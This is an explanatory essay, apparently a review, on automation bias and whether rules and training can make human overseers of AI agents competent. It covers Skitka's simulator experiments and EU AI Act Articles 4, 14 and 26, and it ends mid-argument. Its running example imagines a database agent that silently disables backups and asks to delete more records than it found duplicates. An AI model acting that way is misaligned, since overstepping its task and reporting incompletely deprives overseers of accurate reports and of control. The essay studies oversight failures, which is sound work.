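# Automation bias and the human oversight of AI agents: whether rules and training can produce the competence that oversight requires

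## What automation bias is and what an overseer of an AI agent has to do

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it themselves, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists began to measure it in flight simulators in the 1990s. It matters for AI because laws and company policies make a person, the overseer, responsible for monitoring an AI system and for correcting, stopping or overriding it. These rules rely on the overseer's ability to tell when the system is wrong. Errors are harder to recognize with AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction in between.

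Suppose an online shop has an agent remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the shop's database administrator must approve any deletion. After about forty steps, the agent asks for permission to run a script that deletes 1,312 records. The request includes a one-line explanation ("remove confirmed duplicates") and buttons to approve or reject it. The administrator has approved every earlier request and regretted none of them. But the log of an earlier step, two clicks away, shows that the agent found only 900 duplicates. The administrator must decide whether the deletion is safe.

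This arrangement puts a human in the loop, which means the system cannot carry out the action until a person consents. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for anyone who watches a system and can step in. If the administrator approves without opening the log, they make a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. Suppose the agent also switched off the nightly backup at step 12 and did not flag it, though the log records it. An administrator who overlooks that line makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

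Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count a wrong approval as automation bias only if contrary evidence was present. If the log had contained no count of duplicates, and nothing else had pointed to a problem, the same click would have been a mistake but not automation bias. They would also exclude errors that people make because their workload leaves no reasonable time to check. The distinction matters for remedies because training cannot help a person see what the log leaves out.

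Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the administrator never opens the log. In the strong form, the administrator sees both numbers and approves anyway, thinking the agent must have found more duplicates since. Researchers have proposed two explanations for these forms. People may use the machine's output as a shortcut to save effort, or they may overtrust the machine, crediting it with more ability than it has.

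### The experiment behind the measure

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting failures in an automated aid and counting how many of them people catch. This method goes back to an experiment with a simulated flight task, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail an experiment with the same design and matching figures.

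Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone, for a total of 100 events. Half also had an automated aid, a message window that announced events and recommended the response. The aid failed to announce six events, and on six others it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right, so anyone who kept checking the instruments had the information to respond correctly every time.

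Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, or 41 percent. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Commission errors were more common: students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Commission errors have no comparison group, because students without the aid received no directives.

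The abstract of the 1999 article states that participants without automation outperformed those who had it. But Skitka's report to NASA shows that, over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Their advantage came from the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, where they got 83 right and students without it got 72. Subtracting these figures from the totals shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it got fewer than six right, while students without it got almost all 12.

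As overseers, the students had a catch rate of about 47 percent, where the catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the overseer detects. They also missed about five events that the aid had announced correctly, so the students and the aid together scored roughly what the aid would have scored alone.

Simple overtrust does not explain these errors well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. Asked afterwards, they put its reliability in announcing events at 81 percent on average, when it was 94 percent. Students who made more errors did tend to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and relieved them of the job of watching, but they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so the correlation cannot show whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

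These were students with brief practice and nothing at stake, and the system was a decision aid that recommended actions, not an agent that took them. But professionals have made the same kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study by Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter when using a traditional checklist.

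### Why reliable systems get less checking

Automation bias is related to complacency, which Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe as the failure to monitor an automated system adequately. They treat the attention a person gives to monitoring as central to complacency, whereas automation bias concerns how people respond to a system's output or to the absence of an alert. The two overlap heavily in omission errors, where a person who is not monitoring the system has only its alerts to rely on.

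Competition for attention is part of the explanation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people with no pilot training watched for malfunctions in a flight simulation. They detected more than 70 percent when they did this by hand. When automation took over the monitoring and they also had to steer and manage fuel, their detection rate fell substantially. It did not fall when supervising the automation was their only task. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking studies that are consistent with this. Operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated display, and moving it to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem.

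Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias, because Jovchevski and colleagues point to a review of medical studies that found the bias in single tasks too, such as reading scans for cancer. The effort of checking also plays a part. If a system is wrong once in a hundred times, ninety-nine out of a hundred checks will find no error, and each takes time that could go to other work. Merritt and colleagues allow that shifting attention away from a highly reliable aid may be a rational strategy, but it fails when the aid makes a mistake and the overseer needs to catch it.

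People also learn to trust a reliable system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when a person diverts attention from such a system and nothing bad follows for some time. A person who skips a check and sees no harm can't tell whether the check was unnecessary. In one study that Merritt and colleagues cite, people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

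People's minds also wander. Gouraud and colleagues collect estimates that people spend between 24 and 60 percent of their time on thoughts unrelated to their task, and they report a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more under higher automation when the pilots had no interaction with the system. They consider it unsettled whether mind wandering causes complacency or results from it. Either way, the person loses situation awareness, which researchers divide into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A failure at the first level undermines the other two. The database administrator would have to see that the agent is trying to delete 1,312 records, understand that this exceeds the number of known duplicates, and foresee that without last night's backup the shop could not restore them.

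An overseer can be too suspicious. People who have seen an algorithm err sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. An overseer who refused every request from the agent would catch all the bad ones but would also stop the agent from doing useful work.

### From one recommendation to a chain of actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from decision aids. A decision aid makes a recommendation, and a person compares it with other evidence and then acts. An agent acts itself, such as by running a command, sending a message or changing a record. It does this through tool calls, which are instructions to other software. To judge a tool call, the overseer has to know what the command will do in the shop's actual database. The agent's one-line description may not make that clear, even if it states the plan accurately.

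The steps also depend on one another. If the agent adopted a wrong rule for matching customers at step 5, every later step can look correct given that rule, and the request at step 40 may contain no visible flaw. The overseer then has to judge the plan and its history, including any revisions the agent made along the way. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Longer tasks give the overseer more history to check for each request, and the report also notes that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

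An agent that is right at almost every step can still make errors in many of its runs. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and a task takes 50 steps, the chance that every step is right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent. About four runs in ten therefore contain at least one error. Yet an overseer who approves each step sees a system that is almost always right, which is when people stop checking. Real errors are not independent, and many are harmless, so these figures are only illustrative.

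The evidence available for checking also differs. Skitka's students had gauges that were always accurate, always in view and independent of the aid. The overseer of an agent often works from a log that is incomplete or so long that nobody reads it, or from a summary the agent wrote. That summary is not an independent check, because if the agent misunderstood the task, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

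Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. A wrong diagnosis on a screen does no harm until somebody acts on it, but deleting a record without a backup, completing a payment or sending an email takes effect at once, and an overseer who finds the error in the log an hour later can only limit the damage. An approval prompt can give the overseer more time than participants had in Skitka's cockpit simulation. A gauge event there lasted ten seconds, while an agent that needs consent can in principle wait until the overseer has looked.

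Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list agentic systems that act across multiple steps among the developments that call for new forms of oversight. They distinguish three things oversight can achieve, from easiest to hardest: people can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors and decide whether to override it, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Someone answering an approval prompt has to do the second. The experimental evidence so far suggests that even this is a lot to ask of one person for a whole working day.

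### Competence and authority

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that the administrator would have to meet to do the job well. They propose these as jointly necessary and sufficient for effective oversight, where the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this condition, and so does a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's objections.
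- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what they would bring about.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders off.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due.

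Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. They deliberately leave competence off the list because the conditions describe a person in a particular situation. A competent person is more likely to gain epistemic access and keep self-control, and an incompetent one is unlikely to be effective. But even an expert database administrator lacks epistemic access if the agent's log omits the count of duplicates.

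Authority is the overseer's power to override the system without penalty. It is mainly a part of causal power, but penalties also affect the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues observe that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it. Competence is the ability to notice that the system is wrong and to respond correctly. An organisation can grant authority quickly by changing permissions and rules, but it cannot create competence that way. Overseers' sense of their own competence can, however, depend on their authority. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. These results are self-reports, not measures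 of knowledge, but they give some reason to doubt that people who can only watch will keep trying to understand the system.

Competence consists of domain skill, knowledge of the system, and sustained attention. Domain skill lets the administrator tell a true duplicate from two relatives who share an address. Knowledge of the system means knowing how this particular agent fails, which steps it takes without asking, and whether its summaries describe what it intended or what it did. Domain skill and knowledge of the system both contribute to epistemic access. Sustained attention falls under self-control and depends heavily on the job as well as the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on the psychology of work design, links self-control to a stimulating task and to the overseer's autonomy. Using the agent can weaken attention, through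 approval fatigue, and domain skill, through lack of practice.

The evidence is mixed on whether strong domain skill makes up for weak attention. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readings in which wrong advice from a decision aid reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. They also cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones.

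People who know the right procedure may not follow it either. Aviation Today describes simulated flights on which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators that would confirm or rule out a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. The same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

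## What the rules require of overseers, and who has to make them competent

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has three provisions on the competence of people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 lists what a system must enable an overseer to do. Article 26(2) governs whom an organisation may assign to the job. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 4 and postponed the other two.

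The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the shop example, the company that sells the agent is the provider and the shop is the deployer. None of the three articles places a duty on the database administrator.

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety-relevant AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, hiring and credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that removes duplicate customer records would normally not be high-risk, so only Article 4 of the three articles would apply to it. If the shop used an agent to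 screen job applicants, all three would be relevant.

### What the provider must make possible

The current wording of the Act appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text. Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14(4) then requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

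- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this list describes competence. Interpreting an output takes knowledge of the system and usually domain skill, and monitoring takes sustained attention. Overriding or stopping the system also depends on having the authority to do so.

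But Article 14 is a rule about products. It requires the provider to make good oversight possible, but does not expressly require anyone to check that a particular overseer is capable of it. If the provider of a hiring agent supplies a clear log, an accurate manual and a working stop button, it has a good argument that it has complied, even if the recruiter using the agent has never opened the log.

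Article 14 also fits decision aids better than agents. Its clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. The Act's definition of an AI system covers varying levels of autonomy, so it includes agents, but Article 14 does not expressly require an agent to wait for consent before it does something irreversible. The closest provision is Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An authority could argue from this that an agent allowed to reject applicants needs an approval step, because a stop button would not undo rejections already sent.

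Providers have some duty to inform and train as well. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's limitations, its expected accuracy and the oversight measures. Under Article 9, on risk management, providers must also train deployers "where appropriate" and consider what training they can expect the deployer to have. A provider could therefore assume that users are trained while the deployer assumes that the instructions are enough.

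The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it deems it disproportionate.

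### Whom the deployer may assign

Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define any of these terms. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

Article 26(2) sets a condition on who can be assigned oversight. It does not require the deployer to train anyone, and a deployer that already employs a suitable person can appoint that person. A deployer that employs nobody suitable has to train someone, hire someone or stop using the system. This is stricter than a duty to make an effort, because a shop that ran a course for its recruiter has still breached the article if the recruiter cannot do the job afterwards.

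Whether an overseer is competent is hard to establish, because Article 26 contains no test, no minimum qualification and no requirement to record how the deployer judged the overseer's competence. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, which may fill part of this gap.

Article 27 requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment must include a written description of how they will carry out human oversight, and they must notify the supervisory authority of the results. The authority could learn from this who will review the system's decisions and when, but not how many of the system's errors those people catch.

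### The clause on automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the Act sets out the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one named in the Act. The legislative record does not explain why this bias was chosen. The European Parliament had warned in an opinion that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and may miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. It called for oversight based on appropriate training. The recitals of the final law, which give the reasons for its provisions, no longer contain this explanation.

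The clause, as worded, binds only providers. But the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and the deployer controls many of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and accountability alongside interface design. A provider can redesign a confusing screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving one recruiter 600 applications to approve in a day.

They therefore read a second duty into Article 26(2). They argue that if lawmakers considered automation bias important enough to name in the article on oversight, the "necessary" competence, training and support must include what overseers need to stay aware of it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible rather than certain. Courts have not had a chance to rule on it, because neither article applies yet.

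It is also unclear how much a provider has to do. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the clause requires more than notifying users, for example by printing a warning in the manual that they may rely on the system too much. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they think a provider that never assesses whether its warnings work makes that requirement meaningless. On their reading, the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence of a breach. This interpretation is demanding, and a provider could answer that the text only requires it to enable awareness, and only as far as appropriate and proportionate.

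Even on the demanding interpretation, a breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, like intent, which courts do establish. But a single wrong approval rarely shows bias, because the overseer may have been careless or may have weighed the evidence and judged it badly. Showing bias usually takes an experiment over many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating a workplace for one after the event would cost too much. There is also no standard test of a person's susceptibility to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier compare this with tests for unconscious prejudice, where psychologists still dispute how well the tests predict behaviour.

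They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical route. An expert could review what the provider and deployer told the overseers about the bias and check the system's records, such as approval times, for signs of inattention. Deployers of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log showing that a recruiter approved 400 rejections in a row at two seconds each, despite contrary evidence in the applicants' files, would indicate inattention much more strongly than one mistaken click.

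Proving automation bias also requires knowing the right answer. This is easy for the customer database, where a record either is a duplicate or is not, but it can be very difficult in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider states that its system selects candidates from every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. If the overseer approves the list, it's hard to tell whether they deferred to the machine or used their own judgement.

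The clause could also make oversight worse by leading overseers to reject too many good outputs. A provider that fears liability for automation bias has reason to design its system to encourage rejection, for example by having it display warnings that its results may be wrong. This would harm the deployer, whose staff would throw away good outputs, and the people whom those outputs would have helped.

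One gap in the oversight rules is that providers can exempt some systems for Annex III purposes from the high-risk category, and therefore from Article 14, by assessing that they pose no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. The exemption therefore assumes that people will exercise independent judgement, which automation bias undermines. The provider must document its assessment, and national authorities can request it, but no authority has to review it beforehand.

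### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 is broader than Articles 14 and 26. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk, and everyone who operates or uses AI on their behalf, including contractors.

From 2 February 2025, it required these organisations to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The new version adds that they need not guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual. Under both versions, organisations must take into account people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the system will be used.

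The old version was already an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to reach a result, as the words "to their best extent" made clear. But the effort had to aim at sufficient literacy, and an authority could ask whether the staff knew enough for what they did with the system. Suppose the shop had shown its administrator a one-hour video on chatbots and then asked them to approve deletions by an agent. Under the old text, the authority could have argued that the administrator's literacy was insufficient. Under the new text, it could argue only that the video did not support the development of literacy or that the shop ignored the context of use, and both arguments are weaker.

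The European Union explained in a recital to the amendment that stakeholders had reported that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every type of organisation. Data also indicated that the obligations added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The EU nonetheless described AI literacy as a strategic priority regardless of obligations and sanctions. The amendment also shifts some of the work to public bodies. The Commission and the member states must support organisations' efforts, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

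The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, explains how to meet the new duty in its guidance *AI literacy*. Organisations should give their people a general understanding of AI and consider the risks of each system in the context where it is used. They do not need a standardised course, an external certificate or an AI officer. The regulator's further advice, taken as a whole, goes beyond what Article 4 requires. It recommends that organisations identify who works with which system, design measures to fit, record them, and regularly evaluate whether they met their objectives. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, moving on to the technology the organisation uses, and finishing with training for specific roles.

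Even a high level of AI literacy, as the law defines it, would not make someone competent to oversee a particular system, because the definition does not mention domain skill or attention.

### What applies now, and what a breach can cost

As of October 2026, only Article 4 of the three articles applies. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved this to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems in regulated products. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready on time.

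Article 111 exempts high-risk systems from these duties if they were already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. A recital explains that one unit is enough, so a provider that lawfully sold a single copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that type and model, unchanged, without the new duties. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may matter less for agents than for fixed products, because providers update agents often, and an update that significantly changes the design ends the exemption.

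The amendment largely removes AI in machinery from the Act and instructs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements to be carried over include Article 14, so a machine's AI should still have to be open to effective oversight. They do not include Article 26, which requires the operator to assign competent people to that oversight.

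Once Articles 14 and 26 apply, breaching either can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger ones that the amendment now includes, the limit is the lower of the two. The provider would be the one fined for a breach of the automation bias clause, because it has a general duty to make the system comply.

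Article 4 is not on the list of provisions to which this EU-wide fine applies, but a breach can still have legal consequences. There are three routes:

- Member states must lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so whether the shop can be fined for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, can impose fines on the €15 million scale for any infringement, including of provisions missing from the list. Its power extends mainly to companies whose AI system runs on their own general-purpose model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It could fine the developer of such an agent for breaching Article 4. It could not fine the shop, which is a separate deployer under national supervision.
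- The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, in particular if harm results. That could matter in a dispute over the damage, even if no authority imposes a fine.

### Rules outside the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The restriction does not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision.

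A company could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities ruled this out in their 2018 guidelines, which say that human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, on a German credit agency's scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how decisions were made in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a loan decision can count as automated if the preceding score was decisive, even when the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, have well-informed staff and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if those staff always follow the score.

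This gives automation bias a legal consequence whether or not anyone is aware of the bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision, and they find it unclear how involved the human must be.

The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". One factor in judging this is the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The statute does not say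 what skills the person involved must have, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

California's privacy regulator has more specific rules on automated decision-making, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A business whose reviewers don't meet these conditions must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

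Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is the only one of these texts written specifically about AI agents. It recommends that organisations define when an agent needs human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It warns of automation bias when an agent has performed reliably in the past. It also recommends training overseers to recognise common agent failures and regularly auditing whether the oversight works. This advice comes closest to what the shop's administrator would need, but the framework is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own.

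### The duties compared

| Duty | Competence it presupposes | Who must supply it | How it is tested | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4): enable oversight of high-risk systems | Ability to understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system while staying aware of automation bias | Provider, through design and instructions | Assessment of the system before sale; no express test of overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028, a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
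| AI Act, Article 14(5): confirm biometric matches | Ability of two people to verify a match separately | Deployer | No set test | Deployer may not act on the match |
| AI Act, Article 9(5): train deployers where appropriate | Enough background to benefit from the provider's training | Provider | Review of the provider's risk management | Same dates and fine as Article 14(4) |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): assign suitable overseers | "Necessary" competence and training, with authority and support | Deployer, by selecting, training or hiring | No set test | Same dates and fine as Article 14(4) |
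| AI Act, Article 4: support AI literacy | None in advance; measures must fit people's existing knowledge | Provider and deployer, each for its own people | Review of the measures, usually from records | National penalties; AI Office fines for some companies; possible breach of a duty of care |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Competence to change the decision | Organisation making the decision | Case by case, by the person's real influence | Decision counts as automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies |
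| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Enough for "meaningful" involvement; no stated skills | Organisation making the decision | Case by case, including the extent of profiling | Safeguards apply, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Ability to interpret, use and analyse the output | Business making the decision | Against three stated criteria | Duties to notify, explain and usually offer an opt-out |
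| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Ability to recognise common agent failures | Organisation using the agent | Regular audits of oversight | No penalty under the framework |

### Where the rules build competence and where they assume it

Critics often say that oversight laws assume competent overseers without doing anything to create them. This is largely true of the GDPR, the UK act and California's regulations. These define when human involvement in a decision counts, and an organisation with incompetent reviewers must follow the rules for automated decisions instead. That may give it a reason to train its reviewers, but these provisions do not require it to.

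The claim is only partly right about Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires providers to supply some of what overseers need to be competent, such as understandable outputs and accurate instructions. Article 26(2) is worded as if competent people already existed and the deployer only had to choose them. In practice, a deployer that cannot find such people has to train some or give up the system.

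The claim is wrong about Article 4, which does impose a duty to build general AI literacy, although since July 2026 it has not required a particular level. Of the three AI Act provisions, Article 4 is the only one that applies today and the only one likely ever to cover agents outside the high-risk group.

The Act sets much more exact testing requirements for AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Under Article 9(8), providers must test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. No article expressly requires anyone to measure what share of a system's errors an overseer catches, before or after they start work. An AI hiring agent could therefore be sold with a documented error rate, while the recruiter responsible for catching its errors has only a certificate showing that they attended training.

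## The case that legal duties and training can produce competent overseers

There are two replies to the complaint that oversight laws merely assume competence. The first is that a deployer required to assign a competent overseer has reason to recruit, train and pay one, so the law need not prescribe how. The second is that supervising automation is a skill people can learn, so the remedy for weak oversight is better and more specific training. The two replies depend on each other, because a legal duty achieves little if nobody can teach the skill, and employers have little reason to pay for good training without a legal duty.

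### How a duty could create demand

Suppose the shop wants an agent to screen job applicants. Once Article 26(2) of the AI Act applies, the shop must find a competent overseer or risk a fine. It could hire an experienced recruiter, train one it already employs, or choose an agent whose decisions are easier to check. The shop knows its vacancies and budget better than any legislator, so it can probably find a cheaper way to comply than a course required by statute.

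If many deployers do the same, good overseers become scarce and better paid, which gives more people a reason to learn the job. The duty also helps current overseers. A recruiter told to approve 600 applications a day can answer that the law requires overseers to have support as well as competence.

A prescribed syllabus would also go out of date. One written in early 2024, when the EU was finishing the AI Act, would probably have covered chatbots and scoring systems and been little help to an administrator who now approves an agent's deletions. A duty to assign someone with the "necessary" competence adapts to whatever system the deployer uses. The GDPR already takes this approach. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of data protection law, but prescribes no degree or exam.

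The argument works only if deployers can tell a competent overseer from an incompetent one, or suffer when they choose badly. Both conditions are doubtful in hiring. A careless recruiter gets through more applications per hour than a careful one, and applicants whom the agent wrongly rejected rarely learn why. The shop could spend very little on oversight for years without noticing a problem.

Nobody can yet observe what demand Article 26 creates, but Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank Interface, reports that organisations of every size run training programmes, with separate programmes for developers, administrators and legal staff. We would expect this if legal duties create demand for training, although many firms would have trained their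 staff anyway. In an international survey cited in the brief, 77 percent of employers planned to retrain staff or extend their skills to work alongside AI.

It is less clear that the training produces competent overseers. Velasco and colleagues argue that corporate courses mostly aim at productivity, so employees can become good at writing prompts without learning to recognise when a model's output is misleading. They write that because no certificate is required, the training market has "no quality floor" and rewards courses that look compliant. A duty creates demand for whatever counts as compliance, which for Article 4 is mostly training and records of it. Article 26(2) concerns the overseer's competence and not just the employer's efforts, so it could do better, but only if somebody checks that overseers are competent.

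### What aviation adds to a duty

Aviation is the best example for the view that competence can be taught. Automated systems now handle much of routine flying, so airline pilots spend a lot of their time supervising them. They need a licence and a rating for the type of aircraft they fly. They must also keep flying regularly and pass recurring checks, usually in a simulator. A pilot who fails a check cannot carry passengers again until they have retrained and passed.

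The rating for a particular type matters because similar machines can behave differently in an emergency. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Airbus and Boeing airliners. Airbus sets hard limits, which block commands that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control, while Boeing sets soft limits, which the pilot can override after a warning. Pilots usually stick to one type, partly because training them on another is expensive. The administrator in the shop needs to know things that a general course on AI cannot teach, such as whether this agent asks before it switches off a backup.

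Good automation seldom fails, so a pilot who learns only on the job sees few failures. An instructor using a simulator can stage several failures in one morning, including some the pilot may never meet in a career, and watch how the pilot responds.

Cars show what happens without such a regime. Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers learn about automated steering and braking mostly by using them, and sometimes get new functions through a software update that comes with written notes but no exam. A driving licence certifies that someone can drive, which is a different skill from supervising a car that steers itself. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes in its investigations of Tesla's Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added alerts and checks,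 but still required no training.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that users of such systems need qualification standards. But their own material suggests that knowledge would not be enough. Shortly before the first fatal Autopilot crash in the United States, in 2016, Tesla's president at the time tested the system and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

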